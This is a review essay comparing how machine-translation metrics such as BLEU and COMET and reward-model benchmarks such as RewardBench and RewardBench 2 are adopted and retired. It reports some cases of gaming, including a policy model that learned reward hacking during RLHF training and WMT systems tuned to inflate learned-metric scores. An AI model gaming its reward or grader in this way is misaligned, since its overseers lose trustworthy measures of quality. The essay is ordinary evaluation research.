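Learned metrics agree with human ratings more closely than BLEU does. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) tested metrics on three language pairs with detailed human ratings from the 2023 WMT data. COMET's average correlation with those ratings was 0.92. BLEU's was 0.78 when they scored each sentence separately and averaged the results.

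Cavalin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 for ordinary BLEU, which pools the counts over the whole test set, and they urge researchers to stop pooling. That figure looks doubtful because of two of their other results. When they averaged pooled BLEU over 1,000 random resamples of each test set, the averages should have been close to the original scores, but the two correlated at only 0.53. Pooled scores from a full test set were also hardly more reliable than scores from a single sentence. An error in how the software read the references could explain both results, so 0.78 is the safer figure to compare with COMET's 0.92.

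### What researchers report in their papers

The most detailed survey of translation papers is *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021). It covers 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020 at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), all of which had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared at least two systems. Marie, Fujita and Rubino recorded which metrics each paper used, whether people had also judged the translations, whether the paper tested differences for statistical significance, and whether it copied scores from earlier papers.

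BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human judges. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%. Researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade and shown that they agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences outside the papers that introduced them. Only chrF and RIBES appeared in more than two.

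Other evaluation practices got worse. The share of papers with significance tests peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 included copied scores.

Marie and colleagues use an example from the 2020 WMT competition to show how relying on BLEU alone can go wrong. In Japanese-to-English translation, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU points and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5. The 1.1-point lead was statistically significant, and most papers would treat it as a real improvement. But human judges ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first, and it also had the higher chrF score, 0.536 to 0.535. The chrF difference was too small to be significant, so chrF alone could not have shown which system was better, but it would have given researchers a reason to doubt the BLEU ranking.

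Cavalin and colleagues counted the metrics in 345 papers from two major conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them (98.8%), COMET in 36 (10.4%), and chrF in 30.

The newest count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025, then analysed 3,334 about text generation. Roughly a quarter of these involved translation. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers, and in 87.4% of those that covered only translation. COMET has been the second most common translation metric every year since 2022.

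The drop from 98.8% to 81.5% may be partly real, but the surveys selected papers differently. The two earlier ones searched titles for words, then checked the papers by hand, while Yang and colleagues classified papers automatically, which included some that people would have excluded. The growth of COMET is easier to trust because it appears within a single survey. Even so, authors usually report newer metrics alongside BLEU instead of dropping it.

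### The competitions have already moved on

In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics competition subtitled their results report "Stop Using BLEU". This was close to a public deprecation, though it came from prominent users of the metric rather than its inventors. Four years earlier, Papineni and colleagues had received a test-of-time award for the BLEU paper.

WMT itself no longer ranks systems with BLEU. In 2025, 36 teams entered its general translation task, too many for human judges to evaluate in full. An automatic ranking therefore selected about 18 systems per language pair for the judges, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The ranking combined three learned metrics, two of them from the COMET family, with ratings from two large language models. Human ratings then determined the official order of those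 systems.

The WMT25 organisers made an exception for Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages with little training data, because nobody knew whether the newer methods worked for them. They used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, because it was the best option available for these languages. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that chrF++, like BLEU, has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

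*How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) reports that IWSLT, the annual evaluation campaign for speech translation, has also replaced BLEU with COMET for its official rankings. Unlike BLEU, COMET needs a written source text, which is a problem in speech translation because the source is audio. Organisers must supply a transcript or generate one automatically, and mistakes in it can affect the score.

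Competition organisers can choose a metric for all entrants, and they have past human ratings to justify the choice. A researcher writing a single paper has neither advantage, which may be why papers have changed metrics more slowly than competitions.

### Testing the explanations for BLEU's survival

The simplest explanation is that BLEU is fast and free. Once a reference translation exists, BLEU takes seconds to run and always gives the same result. This explains its advantage over human judges and part of its advantage over COMET. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), COMET took under two minutes to score one set of English–German translations on a consumer graphics card and about 38 minutes on an ordinary processor. But speed and price don't explain why so few authors use chrF, which is also fast and free, uses the same references, and comes in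 the same software as BLEU.

Comparison with old results better explains BLEU's use in recent years. An author who wants to compare a new system with ten published ones can copy their BLEU scores instead of rebuilding the systems. But BLEU was already in nearly every paper in the early 2010s, when authors rarely copied scores, so copying can't have created its dominance. Copying may have helped preserve that dominance and made a second metric less attractive, since older papers often have no other score to copy.

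Familiarity may also help keep BLEU in use. Many authors call a difference in BLEU "small" or "large" as if everyone agreed on what a point is worth. Marie and colleagues suggest familiarity as a motive without testing it, but they do show that confidence in these judgments is misplaced. They replaced one sentence in the Tohoku-AIP-NTT translations with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, which researchers would usually consider a huge difference, although every other sentence was unchanged. A significance test correctly found no reliable difference between the two versions.

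Some reviewers also expect BLEU. In a published set of reviews from ACL 2017, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" because a paper reported a rival metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. Marie and colleagues say reviewers may even ask authors to remove other metrics. Nobody has counted such requests, so their overall effect is unknown, though one bad experience could lead an author to include BLEU in every later paper.

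Cavalin and colleagues give another reason to keep metrics that match text. Learned metrics cover about a hundred languages, while nearly 7,000 lack enough data even to train a translation system. WMT's treatment of Bhojpuri and Maasai supports this argument, but the argument favors chrF as much as BLEU. It also does little to explain why the typical paper uses BLEU, since that paper translates between English and another language, often a well-resourced one.

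chrF is just as easy to compute as BLEU, and the explanations for why researchers still favor BLEU over it are all social: older papers contain BLEU scores, readers feel they understand them, and reviewers may ask for them. An author who leaves BLEU out gains little and risks an objection. Reporting COMET alongside BLEU satisfies the critics without that risk, which is the pattern Yang and colleagues found.

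### Copied scores and the SacreBLEU repair

BLEU's defenders argue that it is valid when used properly. Marie and colleagues accept this, and BLEU's high correlations with human judgments at WMT up to 2020 support it. Proper use means scoring all systems on the same texts, with the same references and software settings, and checking that any difference in scores is not due to chance. A second metric or human judges should confirm the result.

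Copied scores usually fail these conditions, because BLEU depends on how the software prepares the text. It has to decide whether "don't" is one word or two, whether a full stop is a separate word, and whether capitals matter. Marie and colleagues scored the same Tohoku-AIP-NTT translations after several common kinds of preparation:

| Preparation of the text | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 25.5 | 0.536 |
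| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 0.549 |
| Words split by a standard tool | 26.7 | 0.541 |
| Words split more aggressively, punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 0.541 |

The translations are the same, but the highest BLEU score is 2.3 points above the lowest, about twice the gap between NiuTrans and Tohoku-AIP-NTT. An author who compared a new score of 27.8 with a copied score of 25.5 could report a large improvement that didn't exist. chrF varied less, but its scores still wouldn't be comparable across the rows.

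Differences in training data can also make BLEU comparisons misleading. In another experiment, Marie and colleagues trained several English–German systems that differed only in the maximum sentence length allowed in their training data. Lowering the maximum from 120 word pieces to 60 reduced the score from 30.9 BLEU points to 26.6. Researchers routinely filter their data like this and rarely mention it in their papers. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers drew conclusions from comparing systems that had used different data.

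Matt Post released *SacreBLEU* in 2018 to make BLEU scores comparable. The program takes the translation as ordinary text and splits it into words by a fixed method. It also prints a short "signature" listing the settings, such as the treatment of capitals, the number of references and the software version. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if their signatures match.

SacreBLEU fixes how researchers calculate and report BLEU but doesn't change the formula, so a paraphrase still scores badly. By addressing one of the most practical complaints about BLEU, it may have made the metric easier to keep using.

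SacreBLEU has only partly standardized how researchers calculate and report BLEU. Of the 341 papers with BLEU scores that Cavalin and colleagues examined, 183 referred to SacreBLEU, and 122 gave too little information to tell how the scores were calculated. Marie and colleagues found papers that left out the SacreBLEU signature or compared a SacreBLEU score with one from another tool. Even when researchers copy an earlier score correctly, they can't test whether its difference from their own is statistically significant without the earlier system's translations.

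These problems often occur together. In 2019 and 2020, 17.4% of papers relied only on BLEU, copied at least some scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems with different data. Their conclusions may be correct, but such comparisons can't establish that.

### COMET's own problems as a successor

Replacing BLEU with COMET does not automatically make scores comparable. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English–Chinese translations with two versions of the COMET software, using the same trained model. The older version gave 0.911 and the newer one 0.862. A user with an outdated version of Python would get the older software without asking for it.

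The name "COMET" covers a family of models whose scores differ. Zouhar and colleagues found that 50 of the 417 papers they checked (12%) did not say which model they had used. Their tool, *sacreCOMET*, prints a signature with the model and software version, much as SacreBLEU does for BLEU.

Another problem is that COMET is trained mostly on real attempts at translation, so it can score other input strangely. Empty English–German translations received an average score of 0.34. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced a system's Ukrainian translations with its Russian ones, the score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807. BLEU and chrF give an empty translation zero and usually score text in the wrong language very low, so the researchers recommend running one of them alongside COMET as a check, which gives the older metrics a new but more limited use.

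COMET can also learn associations that have nothing to do with quality. In one experiment, researchers trained versions of COMET on translations labelled with the year of the competition they came from. Human scores had been higher in 2021 than in 2019. The same test translations then received an average score of 0.749 when labelled "2021" and 0.737 when labelled "2019". Nobody labels translations this way in practice, but subject matter or style could have a similar effect.

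The most serious problem for competitions is that developers can train systems to score well on a learned metric, or use the metric to choose among a system's candidate translations, much as in best-of-N sampling. At WMT in 2024, Unbabel-Tower70B used this kind of selection and led on all the automatic metrics, but did less well with human judges. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges rated it considerably below the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

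In its preliminary report on the 2025 task, WMT warned that tuning for the metrics could inflate automatic scores. Combining several metrics was meant to limit this effect, but Kocmi and colleagues note that learned metrics often agree, so a system tuned to one may also do well on the rest. The ranking for English to Egyptian Arabic shows how this can happen. All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both language models ranked Gemini higher. The combined ranking placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth.

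COMET is still a better choice than BLEU for comparing ordinary systems in the languages it covers, because it can give good paraphrases high scores and its scores match human judgments more closely. It is less suitable as the only metric for systems that developers have tuned with COMET or a similar metric. Those systems still need human evaluation, which WMT continues to fund.

### ROUGE, word error rate and Fréchet Inception Distance

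Metrics in other fields have been just as hard to replace. ROUGE compares the words of a summary with those of a human-written one. Word error rate counts mistakes in a speech transcript. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones.

| Metric | Age | Best-documented flaw | Has a rival displaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | introduced in 2004 | rewards shared wording, even when a summary gets the facts wrong | no, though BERTScore is also common |
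| Word error rate | older than BLEU | counts trivial and serious mistakes equally | no |
| FID | introduced in 2017 | depends on the number of images and on an old image-recognition model | no, though researchers have proposed several |

ROUGE is the closest parallel to BLEU. Yang and colleagues found that ROUGE and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, still dominate the evaluation of summaries. They advise against using ROUGE to support claims about factual accuracy, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still reverse a key fact. ROUGE also has the same reporting problem as BLEU. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that 62.6% of papers with ROUGE scores and 63.6% of papers with BLEU scores gave no details of the software or settings.

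Word error rate's long use is easier to justify than BLEU's. It adds up the words a system has replaced, left out or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. Leaving out "not" counts as much as leaving out "the", which is a real flaw. But a recording usually has only one correct transcript, so a good answer rarely scores badly because of its wording. BLEU was modelled on word error rate but is used for translation, where many answers can be correct. Researchers still rely on word error rate for practical decisions. Cettolo and colleagues, for example, advise using automatic transcripts as COMET's source text only when their word error rate is below 20%.

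FID compares generated images with real ones as groups, without matching individual answers. An image-recognition model called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of these numbers for the two groups. A lower score is better. The comparison assumes that the numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution, which they often don't, and the score tends to be higher when researchers use fewer images. Inception was trained on labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals, so it may miss what people notice in other kinds of pictures. Researchers have proposed replacing Inception with newer image models or using a different distance measure, but FID was still a standard score in image-generation papers in the mid-2020s.

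## Reward-model benchmarks and their rapid turnover

Researchers released six general reward-model benchmarks between March 2024 and June 2025, and by the end of that period some of them considered the first one obsolete. Translation researchers, by comparison, have kept BLEU for more than two decades. Most of the changes to reward-model benchmarks affected the test items. The usual metric is still accuracy, or how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

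### How the basic test works

RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, pairs each prompt with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer higher. This accuracy measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A reward model that puts the chosen answer ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 5, although RLHF trains the policy model on the scores themselves. Reward-model training does take the gap into account. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each training pair adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by two points.

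Earlier tests mostly relied on records of which answers people had preferred. People often disagree about such pairs, which limited accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer was better for a reason that someone could check, such as a bug or a false statement. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
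|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | comes from a stronger model or has a high rating | comes from a weaker model or has a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | follows the instruction | often looks good but answers a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or mathematics | code or mathematics with an error |

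The original overall score also included older preference datasets, at half the weight of the other sections because their labels were noisy.

Starling-RM-34B led the ranking at launch, according to Ai2's *RewardBench*. In the later ranking in Lambert and colleagues' paper, it was fifth with 81.4%, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B led with 89.0%. Eighteen of the top 20 models scored above 90% on Chat, so that section could barely separate them. Chat Hard separated the models better, with the leader scoring 76.8% and the runner-up 65.8%.

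### Four alternatives in late 2024

RM-Bench measures how much an answer's style skews a reward model's scores. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat prompts, its creators made each rejected answer by inserting a factual error into a good answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, sometimes by changing a single word. They also wrote every answer in three versions, one short, one long, and one long with formatting such as headings and lists, so each prompt gives nine comparisons. A comparison is "easy" if the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and "hard" if the wrong answer is.

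*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the original RM-Bench ranking with 70.1%. The model scored 89.0% on easy comparisons but 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

RMB differs mainly in its breadth. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that it has 25,845 test cases from 49 kinds of practical use. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. It is designed for any AI system that acts as a judge. The best reward model initially scored 64.3% on JudgeBench.

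*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. The first part of PPE contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second part has 2,555 prompts with answers that software can check. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 answers, some right and some wrong. This resembles RLHF, in which a reward model must compare many similar answers from the same policy model. RewardBench's easiest pairs, by contrast, match an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, and a grader can often tell these apart by style alone.

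| Benchmark | Released | Answers per prompt | How its creators decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 2 | known errors, correct refusals, and ratings from existing tests |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 2, each in three styles | inserted errors, automatic checks and correct refusals |
| RMB | late 2024 | 2 or more | preference judgements |
| PPE | October 2024 | 2 or 32 | human votes or automatic checks |
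| JudgeBench | late 2024 | 2 | factual or logical correctness |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 4, except in Ties | a different method for each subject area |

Scores on these tests soon rose too. By May 2025 Wang and colleagues had trained one reward model that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and another that scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 12 and 9 points above the previous best reward models. They got still higher scores, 85.5% and 78.6%, from *generative reward models*, language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. These took more than 100 times as much computing power per judgement, even before the researchers averaged 32 judgements per item to get their best results. Using them in RLHF therefore takes a lot of computing power.

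### Why some researchers gave up on RewardBench

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, 14 months after its release. Those models already scored above 95%, which left little room for improvement.

They also pointed out two faults. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answers put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by preferring boxes, without checking any mathematics. In Chat Hard, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better for some prompts. Many developers train reward models on GPT-4's preferences, which gives those models an advantage on those prompts.

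Frick and colleagues had already found a more serious problem when they tested whether high-scoring reward models produce better chatbots. They selected nine popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copies wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model's scores determined which answers to pair as better and worse. The researchers then trained the copies on these pairs using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which requires no further scoring. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting chatbots, without knowing which was which.

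Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce chatbots that people liked less. Four of the nine chatbots did no better than the original Llama model. The best one was rated 38 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

Nine models are too few to establish that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign. Choosing only high scorers also makes any real relationship harder to see, much as height is a poor predictor of skill among professional basketball players. That selection would normally weaken a positive correlation without reversing it, but chance could then make it negative. It is safer to conclude that RewardBench could no longer identify the best of the leading models. Frick and several co-authors had helped to build the two reward models that came first and second, although the anonymous voting limits any bias from this.

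In the same experiment, the best predictor of a chatbot's rating was its reward model's accuracy on human votes. Accuracy in the reward model's weakest categories predicted the rating better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy model can exploit any weak area during training. But they compared many metrics and subject areas on the same nine models, so the highest correlations would probably shrink in a new experiment.

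Malik and colleagues found another sign that RewardBench had become less useful. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones the team had trained itself. A likely reason is that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. But the team's own models all came from similar training runs, which could also make their scores more consistent.

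### What RewardBench 2 changed

The biggest change in RewardBench 2 was that it used mostly unreleased prompts. Many prompts in earlier benchmarks came from tests of finished chatbots. If a reward model's training data included those tests, it could score well on the benchmark and also choose good answers in best-of-N sampling on the same tests. The benchmark would then seem to predict practical performance better than it did. Malik and colleagues therefore confirmed that none of their prompts overlapped with 20 common chatbot tests.

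The researchers started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865, in six subject areas. Each area has its own way of separating right answers from wrong ones. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether the answer complies. In mathematics, the researchers treated the most common result among many attempts as correct, then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. In the Focus area, a language model wrote the wrong answers in response to a slightly altered request, and the researchers checked the method but not every item. AI systems still supplied some of the labels, but the benchmark depended less on any single system.

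The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores. Precise Instructions has 160 questions and Focus has 495, so each Precise Instructions question affects the overall score about three times as much as each Focus question.

### How much the four-answer format lowers scores

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. It is tempting to attribute all of this to harder questions, but the format lowers scores too. Outside Ties, a reward model must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones. Suppose it wins 90% of individual comparisons, and the result of one comparison has no bearing on the others. The probability that it wins all three is

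0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. The score falls by 17 points even though the comparisons are no harder than before. In the same way, 95% becomes 86%, and 80% becomes 51%.

In practice, the three comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same right answer. A reward model that gives that answer a high score will probably get all three right. Random guessing would get all three right only 12.5% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but the true figure is 25%, because each of the four answers is equally likely to get the top score. Questions also vary in difficulty. A reward model that gets every comparison right on 90% of the questions and every comparison wrong on the rest would score 90% in both formats. For a reward model that scores each answer separately, the 73% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a best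 estimate.

Two later papers, both of which leave out Ties, provide a check on the estimate. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits each four-answer question into three pairs, while *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four answers together. The table compares their results and includes a four-answer score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculated from Malik and colleagues' figures for the same five areas.

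| Model | Accuracy in pairs | Predicted with four answers, if independent | Actual score with four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 69.3% | 60.2% |

Gemini would have lost 17 points if the comparisons were independent. It lost 11, as expected if they are related. RRM-32B lost 28, more than it would have if they were independent. It is a generative reward model, and reading four answers together is a different task from comparing two. The teams also used different instructions and averaged their results differently, so small gaps in the table mean little.

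Yue and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and RRM-32B on the original RewardBench, where they scored 82.4% and 87.7%, almost the same as their accuracy on RewardBench 2 in pairs. For these two models, the new questions were apparently no harder than the old ones, and the format explains nearly all of the drop. The new questions would probably also be harder for reward models that developers had tuned to the first benchmark.

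The four-answer format lowers scores but can separate strong models more clearly. If the comparisons are independent, a one-point difference between two models that score around 90% on pairs of answers becomes about 2.5 points with four answers.

### How much room RewardBench 2 has left

The highest score in Malik and colleagues' published ranking is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored close to the maximum on Focus (98.4%) and safety (96.7%), but only 66.3% on precise instructions. That was still a large improvement, since the leading models from the first RewardBench had scored below 40%. A Stanford database of benchmark results, which covers 188 models, lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

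Yue and colleagues reported a higher score, 86.8%, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their score leaves out Ties, and the Skywork model would score 84.7% on the same five areas. They used 100 questions from each area to develop written instructions for the judge, then tested it on the rest. Without these instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.3%. With them, its safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. A page of advice could hardly have made the model that much better at recognising danger. It probably learned which requests the benchmark's creators thought a chatbot should refuse. A judge can therefore score low on RewardBench 2 either because it judges badly or because it applies different standards.

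### Choosing the best of several answers

A benchmark has *predictive validity* if its scores predict the outcome they are meant to stand for. For a reward model, that outcome is the quality of the answers it selects or of the policy model it helps to train.

RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors of how well a reward model picks answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Scores on the benchmark's factual questions were the best predictor, while those on its Focus and Ties sections predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests measured those skills directly.

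A strong correlation makes sense because picking the best of 16 answers is similar to picking the best of four. The 113 models also ranged widely in quality, which makes a correlation easier to find than among close competitors like the nine that Frick and colleagues chose.

### Training a policy model

Training results are harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and averaged its scores on nine tests. The policy model averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

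Very weak reward models gave worse results, so the benchmark could identify those. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good policy models, close to the DPO version.

Some reward models with even higher scores hardly improved the policy model at all. They were built on a different language model, Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. Training also went worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the gap remained. They suggest that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model.

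In tests by Malik and colleagues, other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. But the experiment used only one policy model, and technical constraints limited it to reward models that split text into word pieces in the same way. The researchers also recorded each policy model's best version during training, which can hide a later decline.

Such declines can change which reward model looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy model trained with a reward model that had been specially trained for the task. The policy model's quality rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy model trained with an off-the-shelf reward model had a rating of 542. The specially trained reward model looks better if researchers compare peaks, but slightly worse if they compare ratings at step 460.

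### Similar scores, different outcomes

Lai and colleagues found that reward models with similar benchmark scores can lead to different training outcomes. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B 88.5% on the pairwise form of RewardBench 2, and they scored 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes from PPE. The researchers then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy model with the same prompts and settings.

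The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy model improved on separate tests. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the grader raised its average score across eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The second model had learned to earn high rewards without giving better answers, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

Lai and colleagues think the cause was that reward models reached correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model compares a kind answer with a clinical one. It may correctly prefer the kind answer, but only because that answer contains a bulleted list. A benchmark would count this as a success, but a policy model trained with this reward model would learn to write lists.

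To measure the problem, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a mismatched explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. They then counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation also matched. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 with training results, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

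The 0.92 correlation calls for caution because it comes from a handful of reward models, and one collapsed run can strongly affect a correlation in such a small group. The researchers had trained several of the models themselves, some specifically to give matching explanations. The collapse also has another possible explanation. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy model, so Malik and colleagues' finding about shared origins might explain part of its success. The comparison still shows that accuracy alone can't rule out a disastrous training run.

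Wang and colleagues found a smaller mismatch with larger models. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Llama had scored 62.4 before this training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English version | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual version | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
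| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. JudgeBench correctly ranked the English version first but reversed the other two. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the benchmarks, because each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data. The multilingual run therefore trained the policy model on prompts in other languages, which may have been less helpful for Arena Hard. A language model also grades Arena Hard, and if it favours long, formatted answers, it would reward the tendency that RM-Bench penalises.

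### Specialised benchmarks

Since late 2025, many new benchmarks have covered uses that the general ones leave out. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on material that mixes text and images. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines social bias in reward models, including two that each led the first RewardBench when they came out.

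*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), tests how well reward models account for individual taste. It has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a particular user whose requirements are known. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's requirements they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model reached 75.94% in its strongest subject.

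In the main test, however, the reward models were given no information about the user. Ma and colleagues left it out because most reward models aren't trained to use it, and adding it made their judgements worse. Without it, a reward model can only rely on what people generally like. The rejected answers also had slightly lower marks for general quality, which could help a model identify the preferred answer. A score of 76% is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model would adapt to a user if it had information about them. Ma and colleagues did find that their benchmark predicted best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference.

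### The first RewardBench is still in use

Researchers still use older benchmarks after new ones appear. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) used RewardBench 2 together with the four benchmarks of late 2024. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still uses the original RewardBench because it is popular, though it says that scores are nearly saturated and that the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Yue and colleagues report results on both the original and its successor. In November 2026, *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) both tested pairwise accuracy on the original RewardBench and RM-Bench. Nobody seems to have counted how common this is, so these papers show only that the practice continues.

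Some authors may know the old benchmark mainly from other papers. *RightDiff*, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* and *Reason Only When Needed* all list 1,431 pairs for the safety section and 740 for the reasoning section, which swaps the correct counts. The mistake doesn't affect accuracy within a section, but it would distort an average weighted by section size.

Academic publishing is also slower than benchmark turnover. The RewardBench paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, the same year that Wang and colleagues called the benchmark irrelevant. Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, and a conference published the paper in 2026.

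The pairwise format has outlasted the original benchmark. Generative reward models often compare two answers at a time, so Lai and colleagues converted RewardBench 2 back into pairs to test them. This removed much of the room for improvement that the benchmark's new format had created, and most of the models scored between 85% and 93%. Lai and colleagues complained that accuracy could no longer separate strong reward models from weak ones.

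## What decides when a test is retired

Comparing BLEU with RewardBench exaggerates how differently the two fields treat their tests. BLEU is a metric that translation researchers apply to new texts every year, while RewardBench is a fixed set of items, which explains part of the difference in their lifespans. The fields differ less when the comparison is between two metrics or between two sets of items.

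| Layer | Machine translation | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | BLEU, since 2002 | accuracy, the usual metric since RewardBench appeared in 2024 |
| Test items | new texts every year at WMT | six general benchmarks between March 2024 and June 2025 |
| Reporting habit | BLEU in most papers, increasingly alongside COMET | several benchmarks at once, sometimes including the original RewardBench |

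Test items change quickly in both machine translation and reward modeling, but researchers in both fields have kept a metric after seeing evidence against it. Translation researchers kept BLEU, and reward-model researchers still report accuracy, although reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policy models. Reward-model benchmarks are too young to show whether accuracy will last as long as BLEU has.

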